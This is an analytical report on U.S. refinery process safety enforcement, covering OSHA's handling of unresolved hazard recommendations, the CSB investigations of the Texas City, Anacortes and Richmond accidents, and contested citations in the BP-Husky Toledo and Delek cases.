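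Marshall nonetheless concluded that refineries were not resolving hazard and audit findings at the rate OSHA expected of "large, sophisticated employers". His figures give this some support. Unresolved hazard findings made up 5.1 percent of PSM citations at refineries, compared with 3.5 percent in the trial program at chemical plants and similar sites. Uncorrected equipment problems made up 6.2 and 3.7 percent. Refineries might have been expected to have the lower shares, since they usually have more engineers than, for example, an ammonia refrigeration plant. But the higher shares may not mean that refineries were worse at fixing known problems, because inspectors asked different questions in the two programs and a refinery's more complex equipment gives its hazard review teams more to recommend.

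The individual cases are stronger evidence. They show that some companies identified a serious hazard and left it in place for years without recording a reason that OSHA found adequate. OSHA chose these cases as examples, so they do not show how common the problem was.

### When a company may decline

A company need not adopt everything its team recommends. Hazard analysis teams cover a lot of equipment in a short time, and they can misread a drawing or propose a poor solution. OSHA's 1994 enforcement directive gave four grounds for rejecting a recommendation, according to Primatech, a process safety consultancy:

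- The analysis behind it contains material factual errors.
- The change is not necessary to protect the health and safety of employees or contractors.
- Another measure would provide enough protection.
- The recommendation is infeasible.

OSHA's guidance on accident investigations uses similar grounds. Paradies (2024), writing for an accident investigation firm, quotes its requirement that the employer document the reason in writing, based on adequate evidence. The employer should also tell the team. In January 2024 OSHA replaced the 1994 directive with a question-and-answer manual that incorporates its existing enforcement policies, according to *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (Keith, 2024), the notice adopting the manual in Alaska.

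The company with the undersized relief valve could therefore insulate the vessel instead, or show that the team had miscalculated and the existing valve was adequate. It could not reject the recommendation simply because a new valve was expensive, since cost is not one of the four grounds. The 2017 guide is stricter, defining resolution as either carrying out the recommendation or documenting that no actual hazard exists. But it also includes advice from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that companies may adopt an alternative or record their reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

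The hardest cases involve judgments about likelihood. Companies commonly rank findings on a risk matrix, a grid that combines an accident's severity and likelihood. One refinery's team noted that a butane cloud could form and explode if someone opened a filter under pressure. The company ranked this as low risk and did nothing. That could be defensible if several safeguards made the mistake very unlikely, but OSHA decided that the refinery had either misclassified its findings under its own matrix or wrongly treated them as unrelated to safety. Reaching that conclusion requires an inspector who understands the process well enough to challenge an engineer's ranking, and a company can easily present the dispute as a difference of professional opinion.

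### The case for waiting

Delay is sometimes the safer choice. Replacing a relief valve may require the company to shut down and empty the unit, and shutdowns and startups carry their own risks. The Texas City explosion happened during a startup, as did a pump rupture that killed a worker at the Kern Oil refinery in Bakersfield, California, two months earlier. Shutting down a unit just to replace one valve adds a startup the refinery would otherwise have avoided. Engineers also need time to check the rest of the relief system, because a larger valve sends more material downstream. The refiners' complaint about citations for problems already being fixed is strongest when the work has to wait for a shutdown.

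The standard allows this if the company sets a schedule and keeps the equipment safe in the meantime, for example by lowering the operating pressure or reducing the amount of liquid in the vessel. The 2017 guide describes a refinery that had six incorrectly sized relief systems in one unit and put off replacing them. The refinery may have had good reasons to wait, but it had not done a management of change review to test them. The argument about shutdowns does not apply to updating a diagram or rewriting a training manual.

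### A list of hazards as evidence

A list of open recommendations is one of the most useful documents a refinery can give an inspector. Each is a dated statement by the company's own experts that can help prove both that a hazard existed and that the employer knew of it. The inspector does not have to work out independently that, for example, a relief valve is too small. The 2007 directive similarly instructed inspectors to search open maintenance work orders for overdue vessel inspections.

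The same list is a liability for the company. Proof that managers knew of a hazard and did nothing can help OSHA classify a violation as willful, which carries a maximum penalty ten times that of a serious one. After an accident, investigators and injured workers' lawyers will also look for earlier warnings. Before a 2012 fire at its Richmond, California, refinery, for example, Chevron did not follow advice to inspect a corroding pipe. The six-month limit on citations gives the company some protection over older hazards, and Delek Refining later invoked it over old recommendations.

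The people who write recommendations know this, so a cautious team may write fewer of them or describe a hazard as an operating problem. It may also recommend that the company "consider" or "evaluate" a change, because the company can close that item with a memo. In the OSHA documents, one team recommended evaluating the need for a check valve, and another suggested reviewing hydrocarbon detectors and considering one for a cooling tower. A team that has an hour for each section of a unit often cannot design the solution itself, so this wording does not prove evasion. OSHA still cited both companies for leaving these reviews undone.

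Primatech reports that EPA likewise does not accept fear of public scrutiny as a reasonable basis for leaving a hazard unaddressed, though it supports letting companies choose which recommendations to carry out. The right to decline a recommendation in writing should ease the pressure on teams somewhat, because a company can reject a mistaken one without spending money on it or leaving it unresolved.

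Leaving a hazard out of the hazard analysis is also a violation. OSHA cited one refinery because its analysis had not considered how production increases in 1995 and 2000 affected its relief devices. To establish that violation, an inspector had to know about the increases and recognize how they affected the devices. If the analysis team had recorded the problem, the inspector would only have had to check whether anyone had fixed it. A company that wants to avoid citations therefore has some reason to prefer a less thorough analysis, and a refinery with no open recommendations may have either fixed its hazards or not looked very hard for them. The published citations cannot show how often teams omitted known hazards for this reason.

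## Accident investigations: Texas City, Anacortes and Richmond

A refinery inspector samples some of the records from a few units, while CSB investigators may spend years on a single unit after a major accident. For the Texas City explosion, they interviewed 370 people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and tested the surviving instruments. They can therefore compare a company's written safety program with what its staff did, in much more detail than a citation gives. Three of the board's investigations cover accidents at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in 2010, and Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012.

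### Texas City: the overfilled tower

On March 23, 2005, after a month of maintenance, operators at Texas City were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower in a unit that made high-octane gasoline components. Under the written procedure, they were supposed to fill the bottom of the tower to about 6.5 feet and let an automatic valve send liquid to storage as more came in. Instead, they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. By about 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

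The tower then overflowed into a pipe that ran down its side to three relief valves. The pressure at the bottom of the pipe tripled and the valves opened, as they should have. But they discharged into a blowdown drum that was too small for the flow and had no flare to burn what came out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) calculated that about 7,600 gallons of liquid shot from the top of the drum's stack in under two minutes. The liquid evaporated into a cloud, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it at 1:20 p.m.

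The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, 66 of them seriously. All 15 who died were contractors working in or near trailers, and none was needed for the startup. The closest trailer was 121 feet from the drum. BP had a policy of clearing nonessential people from the area before a startup, but the refinery's managers did not apply it effectively.

The operator in the control room had no reliable way to see how full the tower was. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. It was also miscalibrated, with a setting from a data sheet that had probably not changed since 1975, and it showed the level slowly falling while the tower filled. A first high-level alarm had gone off during the night, but operators expected that in a startup. A second alarm, set slightly higher, failed. The glass window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The control system showed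 flow into the unit and flow out of it on separate screens, so the imbalance was easy to miss.

Some of these faults were known before the startup. Supervisors had heard about problems with the level gauge, but they signed off on the equipment checks as if someone had done them. The refinery's maintenance software also let staff close a work order without making the repair. BP's records showed a mechanical integrity program that tested and repaired the instruments, but those records were partly false.

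### Nineteen startups

Investigators used stored control system data from earlier startups to check whether March 23 was unusual. In 15 of the 19 startups between April 2000 and the day of the accident, operators filled the tower beyond the range of the gauge. They kept both the level within range and the pressure within its alarm limits in only one of the 19. They also often controlled the outlet valve by hand, although the procedure called for automatic control.

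Operators kept the liquid level high because it tended to swing during a startup, and if it fell too low, it could damage a furnace connected to the tower. Across the 19 startups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm point and about five hours below its low-level one. Operators understood the danger to the furnace much better than the danger of overfilling, which the procedure did not explain.

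Engineers and supervisors told CSB investigators they had not known about these departures from the procedure, though the data were available to them. Two startups since the beginning of 2003 had probably raised the pressure enough to open the relief valves, and nobody investigated either one. Managers nonetheless certified every year that the procedures were current and accurate, as the PSM standard requires, so an inspector who checked only the certificates would have found no problem.

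BP's policy also required a management of change review before anyone revised a startup procedure. But managers let operators add, remove and edit steps without one, or write "not applicable" beside a step and do something else. On the day of the accident, a trainee checked off the step confirming that the startup had enough staff, although no one had discussed staffing. He later said he had signed off many steps on his trainer's instructions without knowing whether anyone had done them.

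BP published its own investigation in December 2005 and emphasized that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. This is correct in a narrow sense, since an open outlet valve would have stopped the tower from filling. The CSB objected that management had tolerated departures from the procedure for years and had not kept it up to date. The startup data support the CSB on this point. Operators departed from the procedure in nearly every startup for five years, so the company had in effect adopted a different one without reviewing it for safety. The written procedure also had serious gaps, including no instructions for stopping a startup partway and handing it to another crew, which is what happened that morning.

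### Reviews that did not change the plant

BP carried out some of the reviews its program called for but did not fully follow their recommendations. When it combined control of two units in 1999, a management of change review recommended an extra control room operator for critical stages of startups and shutdowns. After BP added a third unit, a 2001 review recommended two operators during any planned startup. Managers brought in a second operator only for certain stages, and not for restarting the tower. BP estimated that running the three units under normal conditions took one person about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting any startup work. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

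The 2001 review had also proposed assigning a supervisor to each startup, with a target date of December 2001. That action item was still open when the CSB finished its report. On the day of the accident, the supervisor who knew the unit left for a family emergency, and no one experienced with the unit took over.

The blowdown drum dated from the 1950s. Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, and BP both had internal standards that called for replacing such drums with safer equipment, such as a flare, during major modifications. When Amoco replaced the drum in 1997, it installed similar equipment and no flare. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery in 1992, but withdrew the citation in a settlement after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. The CSB concluded that a flare system would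 have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

The PSM standard also required BP to show that the tower's relief system could handle the flow it might receive. BP could not produce a study showing this, and by 2005 the study was 13 years overdue, according to the CSB news release. A check of whether the blowdown system was adequate, recommended in 1994 after two serious incidents that year, was also unfinished. According to the news release, the refinery had investigated only three of eight known earlier releases from the drum, but the summary of the full report says that neither owner investigated any of them.

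One important failure at Texas City probably did not violate the standard. BP cut budgets and staff without reviewing how the cuts might affect safety, but the standard's management of change element does not cover staffing or budgets. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA to extend that element to organizational changes. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published by the CSB, lists this as the only one of the board's 26 Texas City recommendations still open, with OSHA's response marked "unacceptable".

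### Anacortes: below the safety curve

Shortly after midnight on April 2, 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes. It was one of six, arranged in two banks of three, that used heat from another stream to warm naphtha, a gasoline-like liquid, before it entered a reactor. Workers were restarting one bank after cleaning when the exchanger ruptured in the other bank, which was still running. The naphtha and hydrogen inside were hot enough to ignite without a spark. The fire burned for more than three hours, and all seven workers nearby, a supervisor and six operators, died.

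The cause was high temperature hydrogen attack. Hydrogen atoms enter hot steel and react with its carbon to form methane, which opens tiny cracks that can join up over time. The damage is hard to find because it can be microscopic and confined to small areas, often near welds, so refineries rely heavily on predicting where it will occur. The American Petroleum Institute publishes charts called Nelson curves, which plot temperature against hydrogen pressure. Engineers treated carbon steel as safe if it operated below its curve.

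The part that ruptured had probably operated below the curve, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014). The institute based the curves on failures that companies reported themselves, often with poorly defined operating conditions. The CSB learned of at least eight other recent refinery incidents in which hydrogen reportedly damaged carbon steel below the curve. The guidance containing the curves was largely optional. It used "should" 27 times and "shall" only once, and it did not require companies to check the actual temperature and pressure in their equipment.

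Tesoro did not check the heat exchangers' actual operating conditions. Its corrosion experts relied mainly on the design conditions and concluded that hydrogen attack was not a credible danger. The CSB estimated that the hottest section, which had a protective stainless steel lining, had sometimes operated above the industry curve used to predict hydrogen attack. Tesoro's own rules required an inspection for such damage when conditions came within 25 degrees Fahrenheit of the curve. Measuring the temperature should therefore have led to an inspection, though inspectors might still have missed the cracks. The CSB thought that steel with more chromium, which resists hydrogen attack much better, would give better protection than inspections. Tesoro used more resistant materials for the replacement exchangers.

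The refinery's hazard analyses did not correct the mistake. In 1996 Shell, which then owned the site, listed general safeguards against hydrogen attack without documenting whether they worked. Tesoro left that analysis unchanged in its 2001 and 2006 updates. In 2006 it also dropped a review of its corrosion program and a related checklist from the hazard analysis because they were "not a legal requirement".

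The team was already working on the next hazard analysis when the exchanger ruptured, and finished it seven weeks later. They still did not identify hydrogen attack as a hazard to the part that had failed. For another part of the exchanger, they counted inspections as a safeguard, although nobody had ever inspected the exchanger for hydrogen attack. They rated the worst consequence of a leak as a disabling injury, even though the rupture had killed seven people. Tesoro's procedure at the time gave teams a list of assumptions to work from. In 2012, the company removed the list and allowed teams to challenge any assumption.

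Staffing that night also departed from the written startup procedure, which called for one operator outside at the exchangers. A supervisor had asked for five more. According to the CSB, operators had become used to bringing extra help because the exchangers often leaked during startups and sometimes caught fire, and the valves were hard to turn. According to a Center for Public Integrity investigation excerpted in The Stand's *Get someone up here. We're all dying* (2016), the job was a training exercise for most of the workers. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one the company exposed more people than its procedure required.

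### The inspection a year earlier

The 2010 Senate hearing left open whether Washington's inspectors had examined the unit that failed. The CSB later reported that they had. The state began its inspection on October 7, 2008, and chose this unit because of its record of incidents and near misses. Inspectors then picked nine pressure vessels at random to check in detail, including the exchanger that later ruptured. They found the inspection records for all nine in order.

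The state closed the inspection in March 2009 with 17 violations. Two concerned mechanical integrity, including missing written procedures for testing emergency equipment, and neither involved the heat exchangers. In October 2009 the state agreed to reduce the 17 citations to three and the penalty from $85,700 to $15,450. In return, Tesoro hired a consultant to audit its compliance. Tesoro used the firm that had done its most recent compliance audit, and the new audit covered only the subjects of the 14 dropped citations.

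The inspection failed largely because of gaps in its questions. Inspectors checked whether the refinery had a system for measuring the thickness of its equipment, but hydrogen attack can crack a vessel from within without thinning its wall. The question lists the CSB reviewed did not mention this type of damage. None of the six inspectors had a background in engineering or metallurgy. They recorded that assumptions were keeping Tesoro's hazard analysis teams from identifying problems, but did not cite the company for it.

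More expertise might not have been enough, however. Tesoro had hired corrosion specialists, who wrongly concluded that the exchangers were not susceptible. To find the danger, a state inspector would have had to disagree with them, ask for temperatures that Tesoro had not measured, and doubt a curve that the whole industry used. The CSB knew of no other unit that was the focus of an inspection under the program and later had a catastrophic accident that the board investigated. One case is weak evidence of how often inspectors missed such hazards, but it shows that a refinery could pass a detailed check of a vessel already close to failure.

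### What became of the citations

On October 1, 2010, Washington's Department of Labor and Industries cited Tesoro for 39 willful and five serious violations and proposed a penalty of $2.39 million, then the largest in the state's history. The department argued that Tesoro had never tested the exchangers for the kind of cracks that tests found in many of their welds after the explosion, according to Safety+Health's *Washington issues record fine in Tesoro explosion*. Tesoro appealed three weeks later.

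Legal motions held up the case for more than four and a half years. The hearing began in July 2015 and took a year, with 102 witnesses. In closing, the state's lawyer accused Tesoro of "systemic apathy" toward safety and said it had broken its own policy by never inspecting the inside of the two damaged exchangers. When asked, the company's former chief executive said no one at Tesoro was responsible for the explosion.

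In June 2017 the judge, Mark Jaffe, threw out the entire case, which by then consisted of 45 alleged violations. He wrote that the department had not shown "by a preponderance of the evidence that Tesoro committed any" of them (Seba, *Judge throws out fines against Tesoro for deadly refinery blast*, Reuters). Tesoro had maintained that it broke none of the rules and that the explosion had an unrelated cause (SAFTENG, *Washington Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals VACATES ALL of WA-OSHA PSM citations*). The ruling was a proposed decision, subject to review by the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals. At the end of August 2017, more than seven years after the explosion, the department asked the board to overturn the ruling and restore the penalties, Claims Journal reported.

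The ruling and the CSB's report conflict less than they seem to. The judge had to decide whether the state had proved specific violations, while the CSB was looking for causes. One of the CSB's main findings was that the industry's own guidance was wrong, so a company could have followed it and still had the same accident. Tesoro defended itself in roughly this way. Its spokeswoman said the judge had recognized that the company's maintenance and inspection programs were based on "industry best practices".

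Washington's next record penalty followed a chemical tank rupture that killed 11 workers at a Longview paper mill in May 2026, and it rests on very different evidence. The state cited the operator, Nippon Dynawave Packaging, for 75 violations and proposed nearly $9.2 million in penalties, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Longview, WA paper mill slapped with record $10M fine in fatal spill*. The state said the company had received three reports that the tank's walls were too thin, and it issued 43 of the citations for the 43 weeks the tank stayed in use after the first report. The company plans to appeal. According to KLOG's *Nippon Appealing State Penalties for May 26th Disaster*, it says that nobody has yet established the root cause and that the state's account leaves out important context.

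If its account is accurate, the state can prove with dated documents that the company knew of the danger. There was no comparable report at Anacortes, because Tesoro had never looked for hydrogen damage in the exchanger. A less thorough search for hazards can therefore protect a company legally.

### Richmond: a leak in a corroded pipe

On August 6, 2012, a pipe carrying hot oil at Chevron's Richmond refinery began to leak and later ruptured. Sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with steel and gradually thin it, had weakened the pipe. The industry already understood this process well. The rupture and fire endangered 19 Chevron employees, all of whom survived. Smoke spread over nearby neighborhoods, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment.

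Chevron's staff had repeatedly recommended inspecting this piping more thoroughly or replacing it, but the company had done neither. When the leak appeared, managers kept the unit running while firefighters and operators looked for the source. This was dangerous because sulfidation corrosion can thin a long stretch of pipe fairly evenly, so even a small leak may mean that much of the wall is close to bursting.

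California's workplace safety agency issued 25 citations and proposed penalties of nearly $1 million. Among other things, it alleged that Chevron had ignored its own specialists' advice to replace the pipe. Chevron contested the citations and later settled.

The CSB saw several similarities between the Richmond and Anacortes accidents. Both companies depended on inspections to find damage when they could have used steel that resisted it, and both upgraded the material after their accidents. Their hazard analyses listed general safeguards without assessing whether they worked. Both companies also relied on American Petroleum Institute guidance that set no minimum requirements for controlling the type of damage involved.

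Tesoro's experts had wrongly ruled out hydrogen attack, and a better hazard analysis might have corrected them. Chevron's specialists, however, had recognized the danger, so another study would have added little. Chevron needed to make sure that managers acted on technical advice and that someone had the authority to shut the unit down once the pipe began to leak.

### How far the investigations can be trusted

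The physical causes are the best established. Investigators tested the Texas City instruments and examined the metal of both damaged exchangers at Anacortes. But Tesoro had kept so little temperature data that the CSB had to estimate conditions in the exchangers with a computer model, using assumptions about how deposits had built up inside them. The conclusion that the steel failed below the Nelson curve depends on this model. Similar damage reported at other refineries makes that conclusion more credible but does not confirm the exact conditions at Anacortes.

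Findings about management are more open to dispute. The CSB blamed the Texas City explosion on "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation", including cost-cutting. BP's own documents give this finding unusually direct support. A 2002 internal report attributed the refinery's problems to a decade of reduced maintenance spending, and the refinery's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". These documents show that managers knew the refinery was dangerous, but not how much more BP would have had to spend to prevent this accident.

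Tesoro's public response to the CSB was less specific than BP's. When the board released its draft report, the company acknowledged the investigators' work "despite the significant and successive turnover" at the agency, according to Seba (2014). Tesoro made its substantive case in the appeal, where the state had to prove its allegations and the company could challenge the witnesses. Because the CSB does not have to prove a violation, it can reach conclusions about culture and design that no regulator could base a citation on, but its findings are also tested less than they would be in court.

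A more basic limitation is that the CSB selects its cases because something went wrong, and it did not examine similar refineries that had no explosion. Investigators with thousands of documents from any large refinery would probably find overdue recommendations, outdated procedures and poorly maintained instruments. OSHA's refinery inspections give this some support, since they turned up unresolved hazard findings across the country while explosions on the scale of Texas City remained rare. Such lapses are therefore much more common than disasters, and the investigations cannot show how much any one lapse raises the risk.

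At both Texas City and Anacortes, a serious weakness had existed for some time without causing an accident. At Texas City, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in 14 earlier startups without an explosion. At Anacortes, a second exchanger made of the same steel and used in the same conditions was also badly damaged but did not rupture. These cases show the role of luck and help explain why managers could believe that their safety programs were working.

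The investigations also differ on whether better compliance would have prevented the accidents. A CSB investigator said that the Texas City explosion probably would not have happened if BP had thoroughly implemented the PSM standard. This claim is credible because the standard required the missing relief system study, repairs to faulty instruments and accurate operating procedures. In the Anacortes case, the CSB argued that a company could satisfy the standard with a hazard analysis that listed safeguards without testing them. Stricter enforcement of the existing rule might have prevented the Texas City explosion, but inspectors at Anacortes would also have needed a more demanding rule or a more accurate industry code to enforce.

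## Contested citations: why a flexible rule is hard to inspect and prove

When an employer contests a citation, OSHA has to prove it to an administrative law judge. Phillips, in *Secretary of Labor v. Delek Refining, Ltd*, a 2011 judge's decision about a refinery in Tyler, Texas, lists four things the agency has to show, each as more likely than not:

- The cited standard applies.
- The employer failed to comply with it.
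- Employees had access to the hazard.
- The employer knew of the condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence.

A photograph may prove most of what OSHA needs to show to cite an employer for a missing guardrail. Under the process safety management (PSM) standard, whether an employer complied often depends on engineering practices that the employer chose, so OSHA must first establish what those practices require.

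### One relief valve, from inspection to proof

The BP-Husky refinery near Toledo contested most of the $3 million in penalties that OSHA proposed in 2010. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) decided the case, *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc., and BP-Husky Refining*, in September 2018. In 20 of the 56 items before the Commission, OSHA alleged that too much pressure was lost in the pipe between a vessel and its relief valve.

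A relief valve opens at a set pressure and closes at a somewhat lower one. When it opens, friction in the inlet pipe makes the pressure at the valve lower than in the vessel. If this pressure drop is larger than the gap between the opening and closing pressures, the valve can shut too early, then reopen and shut again in quick succession. This "chatter" can break the valve or its piping.

Suppose a valve opens at 100 pounds per square inch and closes at 93, and friction in its inlet pipe lowers the pressure by 6 pounds. The pressure at the open valve is then 94 pounds, just enough to keep it open. An inspector has to complete several steps to cite the company for this valve.

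The inspector first has to learn how the process works and what flows through the pipe. Company documents can be wrong or inconsistent. OSHA cited one refinery whose diagrams listed the wrong set pressure for eight relief valves, and inspectors who asked for one unit's operating procedures at Delek received three different sets. At Toledo, all of OSHA's figures for pressure loss came from Middough, a consulting firm that BP was paying to recheck the refinery's 1,800 relief valves in a $6 million project. BP argued that OSHA's policy on voluntary self-audits barred the agency from using this work. The commission disagreed, partly because BP was doing the project to update information that the PSM standard requires.

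Next, the inspector has to find out which engineering practice the company adopted. BP relied on API 520, an American Petroleum Institute code under which the loss "should not exceed 3 percent of the set pressure", although an "engineering analysis" may permit more. BP's policy allowed up to 7 percent at existing valves, as long as the loss did not exceed the gap between opening and closing pressures. In the policy, BP stated that this reasoning was the engineering analysis. The valve in the example, with its 6 percent loss, therefore meets BP's policy but exceeds both the 3 percent limit and the 5 percent limit that BP adopted six weeks after the inspection began.

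OSHA then has to show that the practice applies to the cited equipment. In *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, OSHA's enforcement director, Galassi (2016), warned that some inspectors had cited API relief valve codes against ammonia refrigeration systems, where the codes do not apply. At Toledo, nobody disputed that API 520 applied, but OSHA insisted that 3 percent was the only acceptable limit. It argued that no refinery could use the analysis option because API had never explained how to do the analysis. OSHRC rejected this argument because the code does not require a particular method, and because API would hardly have adopted the option in 1994 and reaffirmed it in 2003 and 2011 if nobody could use it.

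The majority declined to decide whether BP's own limits were good enough, since OSHA had based its citations on the 3 percent figure, and threw out all 20 items. Commissioner Attwood dissented on this point and would have upheld the citations for five valves that lost more than 5 percent. A consultant had advised BP in December 2008 to keep the loss two percentage points below the point where a valve might chatter, and experts on both sides agreed that some margin was necessary. BP had assessed the risk of waiting to fix these five valves but had done nothing to reduce it, and by June 2012 it had not fixed any of them.

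Attwood's account of the engineering is persuasive, and the majority did not really contradict it. OSHA lost these items because it tried to enforce a single number that the rule does not contain. Inspectors can check compliance with a number much more easily than they can check an engineer's judgment.

OSHA must also prove that workers were exposed to a defect, even when the defect is clear. At Toledo, OSHA alleged that one valve was too small for the butane drum it protected. The commission dismissed that citation too, because operators' logs showed that the refinery had emptied the drum about three months before the inspection.

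### What remained of the Toledo case

The judge who first heard the case had upheld only five of the 65 contested items, all for relief valves. Two were too small and three faced too much pressure on the outlet side. BP admitted the defects but had put temporary protections in place, as the standard allows. OSHA argued that the company was still violating a separate duty to document that its equipment met good engineering practice. The commission unanimously reversed the judge on these items. Under OSHA's reading, a company that knew a valve did not comply could not document that it did, so the company would violate the standard even if it followed the rule on temporary protections exactly.

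Nine other items concerned buildings that might collapse in an explosion. BP had commissioned a study in 1994, and OSHA alleged that BP had still not resolved the study's recommendations 15 years later. But for these nine buildings, the study and its 1995 update recommended only that BP "consider" reducing the risk or moving people out. The commission found that BP had considered it and had also taken some smaller measures, such as putting film on the windows. The study's cautious wording protected BP because OSHA had cited the company only over the recommendations, although the PSM standard also requires employers to address a team's findings.

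OSHA won on one subject, the connections between firefighting water and other water systems. The refinery dated from 1919 and still had some of these connections, which could in principle let flammable liquids into the firefighting water. BP's own expert testified that nobody would design a refinery that way today. A BP audit a few months before the inspection had found that the connections did not meet industry codes and should be included in a hazard analysis, but BP produced no such analysis. The commission upheld two grouped items as serious, with a $7,000 penalty, but did not find them willful because BP was already removing the connections and had set a deadline.

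The judge had rejected both of those items, so the judge and the commission did not agree on any violation in the case.

The firefighting water case was easier for OSHA because the company had not done a required analysis. With the inlet pipes, OSHA had to show that the company's analysis was inadequate, which takes far more expertise and gives credible engineers more room to disagree.

### Delek and the six-month limit

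Delek bought the Tyler refinery in April 2005 and hired a PSM coordinator in December 2007. She had been told that the previous owner had completed all the recommendations from earlier hazard analyses, but she found that it had not. Delek had a contractor compile a list, and OSHA obtained it in March 2008 during a four-month inspection under the refinery program.

OSHA's lawyers argued that 30 recommendations were still open. Phillips reviewed each one and excluded 12 that came from the company's property insurer rather than a hazard analysis team, and two more because OSHA had not shown a hazard. That left 16 of the 101 items on the list. Five were high-priority safety items, and Delek had not completed three of those by the time of the hearing. One, from 1994, was for a remotely operated valve on a reactor because of the danger of fire. Another from 1994 was to consider labeling pipes as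 water or steam, and a worker had since burned himself by grabbing a steam line.

Delek said it had relied on the seller's assurances and did not know about the open items. Phillips ruled that a new owner could not reasonably go almost three years without looking at the old analyses. The refinery manager had in any case admitted knowing that some items were open. Delek also argued that its other improvements had done more for safety. Phillips did not accept this as a defense and upheld the citation, but he considered the improvements when setting the $6,300 penalty.

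The Review Commission affirmed this citation in 2015, along with a similar one for old audit findings. In December 2016 a federal appeals court threw out both because of the six-month limit on citations. OSHA had argued that the violation continued for as long as the recommendations stayed open, but Judge Elrod (2016) held in *Delek Refining, Limited v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* that it occurred when the company failed to respond in time. The rule's flexibility weakened OSHA's case. The agency's lawyers had conceded that a company may resolve a recommendation by justifiably declining it, so the court concluded that the provision did not order anyone to remove a hazard, unlike a rule against unsafe machines.

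Under the ruling, a company that ignores a recommendation for ten years may be safer from this type of citation than one that has just missed its deadline, particularly since OSHA rarely visits. OSHA has at times treated a response within one to two years as timely. By that standard, a recommendation from January 2004 was late by January 2006 at the latest, and OSHA could no longer issue a citation after that July, 19 months before inspectors reached Tyler.

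Delek's law firm, ArentFox Schiff, called the decision "hugely important" in *Federal Appeals Court Rejects OSHA's Attempt to Evade Statute of Limitations*, but the decision leaves OSHA some options. Elrod expressly left open the "discovery rule", under which the six months begin when OSHA discovers the facts or should have discovered them. OSHA did not raise this argument, although it had issued the citation within six months of receiving Delek's list. The court also did not decide whether a hazard that still endangers workers might count as a continuing violation. OSHA might therefore cite the defective equipment itself, but it would then have to prove the defect rather than just point to an old recommendation. Louisiana Law Blog notes that EPA has more time under its similar rule, because a general five-year limit applies to Clean Air Act violations.

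The court upheld a third citation, also for $6,300. Delek had no records of inspecting a unit that kept flammable vapor out of a control room, although its own manual called for weekly checks. The company argued that the unit was not "process equipment". The court deferred to OSHA's reading because the standard covers "controls", including sensors and alarms, and the unit had both.

### "Shall", "should" and a company's own rules

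The Toledo dispute turned partly on the words "should not" in an industry code. OSHA tried to set a general policy on such words in June 2015, five years after it issued the Toledo citations. In the original version of *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, Galassi (2015) told inspectors to presume a violation if a company departed from a "shall" in its chosen code or did something the code said it "should not" do. If a company departed from a "should", inspectors were to check whether it had documented that its alternative was at least as protective. A company's internal standards had to be at least as protective as published ones.

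The refiners' trade association, now called American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court together with API and the American Chemistry Council. They argued that OSHA had unlawfully expanded the rule. OSHA settled and published a replacement in May 2016, and the industry groups dropped the case. The two versions differ in several ways:

| Situation | 2015 memorandum | 2016 memorandum |
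|---|---|---|
| Company departs from a "shall" | OSHA presumes a violation | Same, but the company may explain its reasons |
| Company departs from a "should" | Inspector looks for proof of equal protection | No presumption, and no need to document the departure itself |
| Company does what it "should not" | OSHA presumes a violation | No presumption |
| Company uses internal standards | They must meet or exceed published ones | Inspector judges whether they reflect good practice |

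Galassi described the new version as a clarification that made no substantive change. AFPM (2016) said OSHA had addressed "all of our primary concerns". The texts of the two versions support AFPM, because a company that exceeded API's 3 percent limit would have faced a presumption of violation under the first, unless it could rely on the analysis option, and would face none under the second.

This gives the bodies that write industry codes considerable influence over enforcement. API's guidance on hydrogen damage, which was important at Anacortes, relied heavily on the word "should". Under the 2016 policy, a company could therefore depart from almost all of that guidance without facing any presumption against it, and OSHA would have to show that the company's alternative was bad engineering.

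Both versions also cover companies whose own rules are stricter than the published codes. OSHA may cite such a company for breaking its own rule, for example by skipping a test its written procedures require, even if it meets the industry code. This makes the inspector's job easier, since the company has written down the standard it must meet. It also gives a cautious company a reason to write less strict rules. But OSHA recognized that some sites have unusual hazards that require stricter rules, and a company that weakened its rules to avoid citations could still be in violation if the published code did not control those hazards.

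### Fair notice and stale rules

Companies object that they cannot know in advance what a vague duty requires, and that inspectors should not be able to declare a reasonable engineering choice illegal afterward. Christopher Bacon, a lawyer for BP in the Toledo case, said in EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* that OSHA could not second-guess how an employer chose to comply, so long as the company had arrived at its standard through a "deliberative process".

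The objection is partly fair for the 3 percent limit, since a refinery reading API 520 would have seen an exception that OSHA refused to recognize. Industry groups also complained about lack of notice in the Delek case, but the objection was much weaker there. The court rejected it because the standard mentions sensors and alarms by name. Bacon's test also goes further than the Toledo decision, in which the commission ruled only that OSHA had failed to prove the one numerical limit it relied on. If deliberation were enough, a company could comply by holding careful meetings that reached a bad answer. The United Steelworkers, which represented workers in the Toledo case, had already made a similar complaint.

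OSHA's main defense of flexible language is that fixed codes go out of date. In 1992 it chose the phrase "good engineering practices" over a list of codes partly because commenters had warned that some codes were already outdated. At Toledo, for example, a single firefighting water system was normal in 1919, so an inspector with only a list of specifications from that year would have found nothing wrong with it. The PSM standard made BP responsible for checking whether the old design was still safe.

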